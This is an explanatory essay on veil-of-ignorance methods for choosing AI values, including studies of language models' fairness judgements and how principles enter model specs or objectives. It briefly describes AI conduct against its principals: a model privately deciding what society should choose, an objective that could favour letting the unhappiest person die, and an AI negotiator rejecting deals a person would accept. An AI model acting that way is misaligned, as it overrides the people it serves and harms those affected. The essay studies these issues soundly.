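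Some later work was theoretical. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that AI should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles and help AI systems reason efficiently about moral questions.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the harvesting game with human participants. Deck and colleagues cite the game in their 2026 paper, but they used AI agents to repeat Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment instead.

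## Can language models answer in people's place?

DeepMind's researchers had to recruit and pay 2,508 people for the harvesting game. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer the same question thousands of times for very little money, in any wording and in many languages. Unlike people behind a veil, it also has no income, caste or class of its own to ignore.

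### A view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, builds an argument on this lack of a social position. Rawls tried to reach impartiality by taking away the choosers' identities. Neuman suggests that a language model might reach it the opposite way, because it learns from the writing of a vast number of people, rich and poor, conservative and progressive, and isn't any of them. He calls the result a "view from everywhere".

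He doesn't claim that today's models have achieved this. A model that recommends redistribution might be reasoning as Rawls did, but it might also be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the kind of language its developers rewarded. All four could produce the same paragraph about fairness. The training text also represents people unequally, since affluent and literate people write more of it, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups.

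Neuman proposes ways to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could describe invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and opportunities, and ask the model to choose a policy, then repeat the question with familiar names. If the model's choice changes although everyone's circumstances are the same, it is responding to the labels. The researcher could also make a historically dominant group the poorest in an imaginary society, to see whether the model helps whoever is worst off there or the groups its training text usually describes as disadvantaged.

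Neuman writes in the abstract that he presents data comparing the judgements of people, base models (trained only to predict text) and fine-tuned models (trained further to behave in particular ways). But the October 2026 draft contains no data, methods or results, only proposals for tests, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis.

The comparison with Rawls is also flawed because his parties have a stake in the outcome, whereas a model loses nothing under any principle. This makes the model more like Adam Smith's impartial spectator. If it chooses cautiously behind a veil, it is reproducing the caution of people who could end up poor. Neuman adds that this detachment may not last, because an AI agent with long-term goals could benefit more from some rules about resources and oversight than from others.

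### Groups of agents choose a principle

Deck and colleagues did collect data. In their version of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, each group consisted of five AI agents, and each agent was a language model with instructions to act like a college student. The agents went through the same stages as the students, but spoke in turns. Deck and colleagues ran the experiment several times with different models and languages:

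| Run | Models | Floor | Maximin | Highest average | Range | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-Omni 30B | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "U.S." models | gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4-Fast | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| English | As in the main run | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
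| Mandarin | As in the main run | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish | As in the main run | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main run, 29 of 33 groups of agents chose the highest average with a floor, as most human groups did. With the Chinese models, however, the groups split almost evenly between a floor and maximin, which hardly any human group had chosen. The main run alone could therefore make the agents look like a better substitute for students than they were.

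It is safer to conclude that the principle depends on which models the researcher picks than to attribute the difference to national culture. Gemini is an American model too, so the main run and the "U.S." run both used American models, yet 29 groups chose the floor in one and 21 in the other. Three models are also too few to represent a country.

Language had a different effect. Of the 34 groups of Spanish-speaking agents, 15 reached no agreement, but 17 of the other 19 chose a floor. These agents began with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety during the discussion. Deck and colleagues don't know why. A developer testing whether a principle could win unanimous support would get a different answer in Spanish than in English from the same models.

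Deck and colleagues also conclude that the AI groups were more uniform than the human ones and reached agreement more often. The comparison of agreement rates is unfair to the humans, because all seven human failures to agree came from the Polish sessions with the mistaken time limit. The North American students agreed at least as often as the Gemini agents.

The agents also differed from the students in that they were paid only in a pretend bank account, took no comprehension test, and could not propose their own principles. Deck and colleagues warn that similar totals don't show that agents and people are equivalent.

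### Four models choose a society

In 2025, Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, asked four openly available models to choose between societies instead of principles. Each society had a high and a low income, and the model read that it would receive one of them at random. The last column shows which society a person who maximises expected utility would choose, if the two incomes are equally likely:

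| Society | High and low income | Average | Best for a relative risk aversion of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 and $10,000 | $55,000 | Less than about 0.5 |
| B | $60,000 and $30,000 | $45,000 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| C | $50,000 and $35,000 | $42,500 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| D | $40,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 | More than 3.9 |

All four models avoided society A. Phi4 consistently chose D, the maximin choice, while gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C. Someone with the median caution in the grandchild studies would choose C, so some of the models' answers look quite similar to people's.

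The models' answers look less human in the second survey, where Dong and colleagues gave each society low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. In society D this can't matter, because both groups earn $40,000. Yet phi4 chose D with high mobility 100 times out of 100, and no model ever chose D with low mobility. Perhaps "high mobility" sounds like a feature of a good society. The choices qwen3 made were stranger. It picked moderate mobility 78 times and high mobility 22 times, although a better chance of moving up can't hurt someone who cares only about their own prospects.

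In the third survey, the models were told where they would start and asked whether they would move. Society B now had moderate mobility and society C had high mobility. When the models started in the high-income group in B, 74 of 93 answers were to move to C. When they started in the high-income group in C, 53 of 90 were to move to B. Dong and colleagues call this a status quo effect, but a preference for the status quo would have kept the second group in C. The question about migration may itself have prompted the models to answer that they would move.

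Dong and colleagues had not yet put these questions to people, so the surveys can't show how closely the models' answers match people's. They do show that a model's choice needs the same checks as a person's. Someone who saw only phi4's first answers might have called it egalitarian and missed that it also had a firm preference between identical societies.

### Dividing things between people

Two other studies compare models with people directly, though neither uses a veil. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models problems that people had solved in an earlier experiment. The task was to divide several items fairly among people who valued them differently.

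One problem had three items, three people and five units of money:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 then leaves everyone with 45. This division is equal and has the highest possible minimum. More than half of the people (55.1%) proposed it. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

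A model might pass over the equal division because it aims for the largest total. Giving items 1 and 3 to person 3 would raise the total from 135 to 140, but it would leave person 1 with at most the five units of money. Hosseini and Khanna found that faulty reasoning also contributed, as the models often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them most and made mistakes when comparing numbers. When the models could choose from a short list of divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude usually picked it too. The other two models still almost never did. So the same model can appear indifferent to equality when it has to find the equal division itself, but strongly in favour of it when that division is on a list.

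Companies have since replaced all four models with much more capable ones. But Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report in *Fair Like Us?* that greater ability hasn't brought the answers closer to people's. They gave a range of models the questions from an experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some questions asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and others whether the pirate would like to swap with someone else.

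The models matched the corresponding person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time. The small model Phi-4-14B did best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61%. Most of the models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted a division in which nobody would rather have another person's share, but often rejected divisions that fell slightly short of this, which people accepted about half the time. Han and colleagues point out that this strictness has a drawback, because a perfectly fair division may not exist when items can't be split. An AI negotiating for someone could then turn down a deal the person would have taken.

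When a swap would benefit both pirates, the models made it over 80% of the time and people less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. This matters for Neuman's argument because the models had no treasure to lose, yet once the question gave them a position, they favoured it more consistently than people did. Being given a role also changed the answers of the older models that Hosseini and Khanna tested. Those models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share, while people's answers barely changed.

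Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mostly by learning to give the most common answer. The other model became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers blame the small amount of human data. But a model that always gives the most common answer hides the disagreement that a veil question is supposed to help people resolve.

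Models can also avoid a choice that most people make. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that, in a question about allocating healthcare, language models chose randomly in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people chose the same patient. The models also rated allocating care according to patients' behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

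### The best case for using models

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which asked GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans to read pairs of life stories and answer "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story was a few paragraphs long and gave details such as income, work, family and age at death.

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, while the model agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified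 the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

The human answers had not been published when the model was questioned, so it couldn't have memorised them. It came reasonably close to them on some trade-offs. The value it placed on a longer life, measured in income, was within 50% of the human value when it answered immediately, though the gap was larger when it reasoned first.

This is good evidence that models learn something about what people want. But Abdel Haq and colleagues present the model as a complement to surveys, not a replacement, and their results support this. They estimate that, on average, 20% of people truly prefer the life that the majority doesn't, so a model that identified every majority correctly would still give the wrong answer for those people. Giving the model a respondent's age, family and attitudes didn't noticeably improve its answers. And when GPT-5.4 answered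 immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

The question also differs from a veil question. Choosing between two lives shows what makes a life go well, which could help with comparing positions in a society, but it doesn't show how much one person should lose so that another can gain.

### Why a match can mislead

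A model can match people's average answer to one question for reasons that don't apply to the next. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but by the final round none did.

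Models may also recognise a famous experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) collected 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers, gave six leading models the instructions for each one, and asked what it was meant to study. The models were right 65.2% of the time. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers, older models were right 50.8% of the time. The two sets of papers differ, so newer models may not account for the whole increase, but models that know more would plausibly recognise more experiments.

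People who know which result an experimenter expects make poor participants, and a language model may have been trained on the result itself. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding has been in print since 1987. An agent that reproduces it would vote for a floor, and one that reproduces Rawls's argument would vote for maximin. Those were the two leading choices in the run with Chinese models, so either vote could come from training data.

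A model that can name an experiment when asked may not draw on that recognition when answering the experiment's questions. A researcher could test this by disguising the experiment with unfamiliar principles, invented incomes and no mention of justice, then checking whether the answers stay the same. When the PIMMUR team rebuilt five well-known simulations to remove recognition and other design faults, the original results often disappeared or reversed.

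### Asking a model what it was trained to value

Better questions might solve the problem of recognition. A deeper problem with using models to set values is that developers have already trained them in what to value.

Suppose a company rewards a model for showing concern for disadvantaged people, then asks it which principle an AI should follow, and the model chooses the prioritarian one. The company trains its next model on that principle and says that an impartial chooser selected it, although the choice came from the company's earlier decision about what to reward. If the company had rewarded talk of efficiency instead, the model might have chosen the maximisation principle, with reasoning that looked just as impartial.

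*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this training can change a model's answers. It compares the responses of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to twelve scales of political attitudes before and after fine-tuning. The base model strongly agreed with every sexist statement on one scale, while the fine-tuned model disagreed with all of them. On average, the fine-tuned version was 11% more liberal.

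Most of that average comes from the sexism scale. Without it, the difference falls to about 3%, and on four of the twelve scales the fine-tuned model was more conservative. These results from one pair of small models therefore can't establish that fine-tuning generally pushes models to the left, but they do show that developers can reverse a model's answer to a moral question.

Neuman and colleagues are more hopeful about where models' values come from. They argue that a liberal tilt reflects the democratic, rights-based writing in the training text, and that models' answers may resemble Rawls's views because the models don't represent anyone in particular. Some of that may be true, but going back to the base model still means relying on somebody's choice of training text, and in this case the base model gave the sexist answers. In his later draft, Neuman accepts that a base model contains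 no hidden "true" morality, and that giving some voices more weight is itself a political choice.

Parents, schools and newspapers shape people's values too, but no single organisation shapes everyone's, and whoever runs a survey usually can't retrain the respondents until they give a convenient answer. A population also includes people who were raised differently and can argue with one another, while a hundred answers from phi4 are closer to one respondent answering a hundred times.

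Models are still useful before a survey begins. A researcher could have noticed from phi4's answers that the mobility question offered three versions of the same society, and fixed the question before paying anyone to answer it. Neuman would also have models compare principles and raise neglected arguments, while the people affected correct what the models say about them. He uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for asking a model what a community thinks instead of asking the community.

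## Can people choose between worlds with different inhabitants?

In the studies described so far, the same people exist whichever option is chosen. The harvesting game always has four players, and the grandchild is born into one society or the other. But a policy on housing, farming or energy can change how many people are born, and which ones. Any veil-of-ignorance method then has to account for people who exist in only one of the options.

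Suppose world X has 1 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and world Y has 10 billion people with a welfare of 60 each. On this scale, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The value of each world depends on what the chooser is told:

| Instruction | World X | World Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will certainly exist, as a random member of the world | 80 | 60 | X |
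| You are one of 10 billion candidates, and not existing counts as 0 | 8 | 60 | Y |
| You will live every life in the world, one after another | 80 billion | 600 billion | Y |

If you are sure to exist, your prospects in each world equal its average welfare, as in Harsanyi's argument. If you are only one of many candidates for existence, your prospects equal the world's total welfare divided by the number of candidates. With 10 billion candidates, you have a one in ten chance of existing in X, so X is worth 8 to you. With 100 billion, X would be worth 0.8 and Y would be worth 6, so Y would still be the better choice.

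So whoever writes the instruction decides between average and total welfare before anyone answers. A respondent could follow either version perfectly without revealing which they care about.

### Must the chooser exist?

Rawls thought that the parties in the original position would prefer the average principle to the total principle. Total welfare rises whenever the population grows by a larger factor than the average shrinks. Going from X to Y, for instance, multiplies the population by ten and cuts the average by only a quarter. A society that followed the total principle might therefore have to keep growing however low the average fell. Rawls expected the parties to want a minimum level of average welfare, because they are trying to do well for themselves and gain nothing from a large total.

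This reasoning assumes that the parties will exist. In 1975, the philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed Rawls's argument for the average, and Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains why the assumption isn't impartial. If a rule would disadvantage women, the people choosing it must not know their own sex. If a rule affects who exists, assuming that you will exist is like assuming that you will be a man. Someone who assumes they will exist can choose X with no risk of being one of the people it leaves out.

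Parfit uses two imaginary endings to human history to show what can go wrong. In Hell One, the last generation consists of ten innocent people who suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, it consists of ten million innocent people who suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. A self-interested person who is sure to be in one of these hells should choose Hell Two to suffer for one day less, even though it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

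Parfit doesn't think we can fix this by making the chooser's existence uncertain. With ten million possible people, Hell One would carry a one in a million chance of agony and Hell Two would make it certain, so everyone would choose Hell One. But he argues that although we can imagine a different history in which we never existed, we can't suppose that we might never exist in the actual one, because anyone making the choice already exists. He concludes that we can't use the veil to decide how many people there should be.

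A defender of the veil could answer that the chooser need not be the person at risk, since Rawls's parties already act for other people and an existing trustee can represent a client who might never exist. The trustee would still have to say what the client would lose by never being born. Parfit thinks that causing someone to exist can be good for that person, but he finds it implausible that never existing would have been worse for them. He would therefore reject a trustee's comparison of 60 for existing with 0 for never existing.

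Counting not existing as 0 also affects the result. If it counts as c instead, X is worth 8 + 0.9c to one of the 10 billion candidates, and beats Y only when c is above about 57.8. Few people would think never being born is almost as good as a life at 60. But when the worlds are closer in value, a much smaller change in c can reverse the choice.

In the version with candidates, caution favours creating as many people as possible, even when that lowers total welfare, whereas in a fixed population it protects the worst off. Suppose world V has 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, which gives it an eighth of X's total welfare. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers X, whose expected welfare is 8 compared with V's 1. Someone who follows maximin prefers V, because it guarantees 1, while X leaves nine out of ten candidates with 0. The cautious person in Buchak's theory, who squares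 probabilities, also prefers V, because they value X at only 0.8.

Maximizing total welfare leads to a similar problem even without extra caution. A trillion people at a welfare of 1 have a higher total than the 10 billion people in Y at 60. Parfit calls this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. For any large population with excellent lives, the total principle ranks some far larger population higher, even though its lives are barely worth living. The average principle avoids this but ranks a single person at 81 above the billion people in X, so changing the instruction only replaces one problem with the other.

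The veil works better when the options contain different people but the same number of them. Parfit argues that anyone conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been somebody else. A policy that uses up natural resources also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy harms none of them, although other people could have had better lives. The veil avoids this puzzle. Given a choice between 10 billion people at welfare level 50 and a different 10 billion at 60, a chooser who is sure to exist picks 60. A chooser who is one of 20 billion candidates has a one-in-two chance of existing in either world. Counting nonexistence as zero, this chooser compares 25 with 30 and picks the same world.

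### Living every life in turn

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested judging what happens to several people as if one person would have all their experiences, one after another. William MacAskill similarly opens *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in order of birth. Rawls briefly describes a related idea, in which the parties are perfect altruists who reason as if they were certain to be in each person's position.

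This version doesn't require anyone to imagine not existing, because a larger population only means a longer series of lives. It also gives the right answer about the two hells, since 500 years of agony is clearly better than almost 500 million.

But imagining that one person lives every life in turn removes risk as well as non-existence. In the earlier society A, where incomes were 20 or 100, that person is certain to get both incomes. They may still prefer the more equal society B because money does more for them when they have little, but they no longer have any reason to insure against ending up with 20. The device also treats one person's loss as an earlier part of a longer life, so later parts can make up for it. Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons applies to this device at least as strongly as to Harsanyi's veil.

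Another approach leaves out the chooser's own fate. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, consider a planner who ranks populations in the far future, before anyone in them has been conceived. The planner looks only at how many people are in each position. If the ranking meets three simple conditions, it is equivalent to giving each position a number and ranking populations by the sum of these numbers over all their people.

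The numbers assigned to lives in the theorem need not equal their welfare, so the theorem does not prove the total principle. If a life at welfare 80 is assigned 30 and a life at welfare 60 is assigned 2, world X scores 30 billion and world Y scores 20 billion. The theorem therefore does not determine how good a life must be before adding it improves the world.

### What it means to be someone with other values

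Even when the population is fixed, a random member of a society may have tastes and values that the chooser dislikes. Harsanyi's observer must compare being a monk who loves silence with being a banker who loves money. Such comparisons are called extended preferences.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. On the theory that people are better off when they get what they prefer, meat is better for Makena and fish is better for Laurence. Neither person's ranking of the meals determines whether Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish. An extended preference compares the two by ranking being Makena, with her tastes and her meal, against being Laurence, with his. If someone can also rank gambles over such possibilities, economists can derive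 utilities on the single scale that Harsanyi needs to average them.

Observers may still disagree about whose life is better, so Harsanyi argued that everybody has the same extended preferences. Tastes differ because of causes such as genes and upbringing. In his view, a person who prefers adventure and one who prefers a quiet life would agree about whose life is better if the description of each life included everything that had produced the taste for it.

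Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this argument for confusing what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In his example, Olga's upbringing led her to value understanding more than money, so she would rather be an academic than a banker. She would still prefer this if each option included the upbringing and tastes that go with the job, because her own upbringing has already shaped the values she uses to judge the options.

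Disagreement like Olga and Neil's can make it impossible to rank lives consistently. Suppose they rank four possibilities as follows:

| Rank | Olga's view | Neil's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Being Neil as an academic | Being Olga as a banker |
| Second | Being Olga as an academic | Being Neil as a banker |
| Third | Being Olga as a banker | Being Neil as an academic |
| Worst | Being Neil as a banker | Being Olga as an academic |

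A fair ranking should respect each person's view of their own life, so Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. It should also respect anything they agree on. Both would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. These four judgements form a circle: Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

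Greaves and Lederman set out this problem in general form. It would disappear if rational people always accepted one another's preferences about their own lives, so that Olga would want to be a banker if she were Neil. But being rational and well informed, in the ordinary sense, doesn't require her to accept that. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of developing the theory has a serious drawback: it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a huge number of lives impossible to compare, or makes the link between preferences and well-being very odd.

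Rawls had a different objection. In an ordinary gamble, you judge every outcome by your own aims, but Harsanyi's observer judges each outcome by the aims of whoever she would become, so the average she calculates isn't the value of anything to anyone in particular. Rawls called such choosers "bare-persons", who are equally prepared to take on any set of values. The parties in his own theory want to protect their deepest aims, whatever these are, and would not gamble on becoming people who reject them.

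A survey respondent is in much the same position as Olga. A devout respondent may dislike the idea of losing their faith, and so rate life in a secular society poorly even if its members are content.

### Which beings go into the draw?

Future people have the strongest claim to be included in the draw behind the veil. Parfit argues that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. Economists who discount the future at 5% a year treat one death next year as worse than a billion deaths in 500 years, which he finds indefensible. If the draw includes 8 billion people alive now and 72 billion who will live later, a chooser has a 90% chance of being one of the later people, and so has a strong reason to care about their lives.

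Animals are harder. Rawls thought that his method didn't extend to how we should treat them, but philosophers such as Mark Rowlands have proposed a veil that hides the chooser's species as well. The effect could be enormous. Here are three invented worlds, with average welfare for a chooser who is sure to exist:

| World | Only humans in the draw | Animals in the draw | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
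| 10 billion humans at 60, 90 billion farm animals at −10 | 60 | −3 | −300 billion |
| 10 billion humans at 60, 90 billion farm animals at 5 | 60 | 10.5 | 1,050 billion |
| 10 billion humans at 55, no farm animals | 55 | 55 | 550 billion |

If the chooser could only turn out to be a human, the animals' suffering makes no difference to the choice, and the chooser prefers either world with farms to the one without. If the chooser could also turn out to be an animal, they prefer the world without farms, even when the animals' lives are worth living, because those lives lower the average wellbeing. Under the total principle, the world with farms is better when the animals have decent lives and worse when they don't.

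These figures are meaningful only if we can measure a hen's welfare and a person's on the same scale. We can learn something about a hen's welfare from its nervous system, its behaviour and its response to painkillers. But if Olga and Neil can't agree about which life is better, it is unclear how either of them should rank being a hen with a hen's desires. Giving every animal an equal chance in the draw is also a moral decision, and people who think a human life matters more than an insect's would object to it.

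Digital minds can be copied, so counting them raises a question that doesn't arise for animals. If an AI system can feel, and a company runs a million copies of it, the system might deserve a million places in the draw. Before assigning places, someone would have to decide whether two computers running identical programs contain two minds or one.

A company could also change the result by copying digital minds. Imagine a world with 10 billion humans who live badly, at a welfare of 20, and 90 billion contented digital minds at 90. The digital minds raise the average to 83, so a chooser who is sure to exist prefers this world to world X, where every human has 80.

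Nobody knows whether any such system would feel anything, and how much a mistake matters depends on the chooser's instructions. Suppose world X also contains a billion machines that feel nothing, and a researcher wrongly includes them in the draw with a welfare of 0. For a chooser who is sure to exist, the average in X falls from 80 to 40, and Y ranks higher. In the version with candidates, the machines add nothing to the total, so the ranking doesn't change.

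People behind the veil can't use self-interest to decide who should be included among those they might turn out to be, because they would first need to know whose interests might be theirs. Somebody has to decide this beforehand, on other grounds.

### "You" could not have been anyone else

Some advocates of a wider veil say that it roughly describes reality. They argue that you could have been born as any sentient being, so it was luck that you weren't a hen in a cage. Critics reply that this is nonsense, because each person came into existence with a particular body, and there was no earlier "you" that could have gone into a different one.

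The critics are right about this. Parfit quotes a woman who wonders who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and he answers "No one". On a view he describes, each of us could only have grown from the pair of cells we did grow from. Even on the plausible rival views, nobody would in fact have existed unless they had been conceived at roughly the time they were.

But the veil only requires people to consider each life impartially, as if it might be theirs, and they can do that without believing in souls that wait for bodies. Greaves and Lederman's account of preferences supports this reply. A sick person can wish to be well while knowing that they will stay sick. Similarly, Makena can prefer being Laurence to being herself, although she knows that she is Makena and could never have been him. She ranks a world as seen from Laurence's place in it above a world as seen from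 her own.

This reply makes the veil less able to persuade selfish people. If you really had faced a risk of being a caged hen, self-interest would have given you a reason to oppose cages. Since you never did, a person who cares only about their own life can refuse to take part in the thought experiment. The veil can still help people who already want to be impartial, because it makes them think about what a life is like for whoever lives it. Someone who hears about torture and feels little may judge it differently after imagining that it is about to happen to them.

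A person can imagine being poor and, with more difficulty, being a hen, but there is nothing to imagine about never having been born. The defence therefore works well for choices between positions in a fixed population, but badly for the choice between X and Y.

### How to ask the question

None of the veil experiments described so far asked people to choose between worlds of different sizes. A researcher could give the same respondents the choice between X and Y under each of the three instructions, and also ask them which world is better without mentioning their own place in it.

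A respondent who picks world X when certain to exist, but world Y when they are only one of the people who might exist, may just be calculating their own expected benefit. A respondent who picks the same world every time probably has a view about how many people there should be. The researcher could find out what that view is by varying the numbers in the question that doesn't mention the respondent, which needs no veil.

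## How would the choices become an AI's objective, and with what authority?

Suppose a developer has settled who people behind the veil might turn out to be, asked a clear question, and found that most people would have an AI help the worst-off. The developer could write that principle into the document that guides a model's training, where people can read and dispute it. Or the developer could fit a social welfare function to a large number of choices and build an AI that maximises it. The function would give exact answers, including answers to questions that no respondent considered.

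### Writing the principle into a rulebook

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to follow a written account of how they should behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses.

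The companies decide what these documents contain. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change and that a group from across the company approves the final text. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Lawfare left open whether outside reviewers would ever have real authority to amend Anthropic's constitution.

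In the Model Spec, every instruction has a level of authority. Developers and users can change defaults such as tone, but they can't change the hard rules, which mostly forbid things like helping someone build a bomb. Suppose OpenAI added the prioritarian principle from the harvesting game, so that an assistant shared by several people would help the most disadvantaged first. If the principle were a default, a company could override it by telling the assistant to put the company's best customers first. Making it a hard rule would prevent that, but it would also bind every business and household that uses the model, including those with good reasons to share help differently.

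OpenAI also restricts the aims a model may have. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and wants its models to follow instructions in order of authority instead of pursuing that goal independently. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would have to settle moral questions for everybody. The October version takes the same approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or "what future society should choose". A principle chosen behind the veil could therefore guide how an assistant divides its time when it has no instructions, but the assistant couldn't use it to justify overruling people.

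A short principle also leaves a lot to interpretation. In the immersive harvesting game, it was unclear whether a slow player in a denser field counted as disadvantaged. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make a similar complaint about short constitutions, since several principles can apply to the same response and a plain list doesn't settle which comes first. Consulting the public doesn't remove the vagueness either. When one earlier project let members of the public propose and vote on principles for a model, the results included "The AI should be fun."

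OpenAI tries to make its rules clearer with examples of good and bad responses to hard requests. The prioritarian principle would need an example about the slow player. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

### From public answers to written rules

OpenAI has already tried to turn public opinion into changes to the Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of at least five requests on which people might disagree. Participants used their own preferences, without a veil, so they could favour the responses that suited their politics.

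A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes.

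OpenAI staff made the final decision. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints, then adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. They didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched their intent. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

Turning a veil choice into a written objective could distort it. A vote for the prioritarian principle in the harvesting game is compatible with several rules, and whoever drafts the text might pick one that the participant would reject. The simplest safeguard is to show participants the draft along with several decisions it would lead to, and ask whether they still support it.

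Training adds another source of error. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can learn to give the right responses for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### Giving an AI a function to maximise

The second route avoids wording altogether. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first posted online in 2014, describes an AI that builds a detailed model of human society and uses it to predict how each person would rate a possible future, from 0 to 1. The AI then combines these ratings into one score and acts to make it as high as possible. Hibbard considers three ways to combine them:

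average: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

minimum: the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

compromise: (f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)) / n

where uᵢ is person i's rating and f is a function that rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones.

Hibbard rejects the minimum, which he presents as Rawls's alternative to the average. He thinks it is politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive democracies help other citizens as well as the worst-off. It also fails when someone is going to die. If a dead person counts as 0 and nothing can save them, the minimum will be 0 whatever the AI does, so the AI has no reason to help anyone else. Leaving the dead out is worse, because it can give the AI a reason to let the unhappiest person die. If three people rate their future at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first one dies, the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

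Hibbard therefore chooses the compromise. Suppose the AI can raise one person from 0.1 to 0.2 or another from 0.6 to 0.8. Maximising the average favours the second person, who gains more. If f is the square root, the first person's gain counts as 0.131 and the second's as 0.120, so the AI helps the first. A different f could reverse this, and Hibbard doesn't specify which to use. Veil choices could help select f, since they show how much people would give up to improve the worst positions.

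Hibbard's own design doesn't use a veil. The people in the AI's model know who they are and may rate futures selfishly. He relies on equal weights to balance their interests, so he uses a rule associated with Rawls without the veil that was supposed to justify it.

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied maximin to language models in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If one set of scores represents everybody, a minority can lose every time. Chakraborty and colleagues instead sorted people into groups with similar preferences, estimated separate scores for each group, and trained the model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group.

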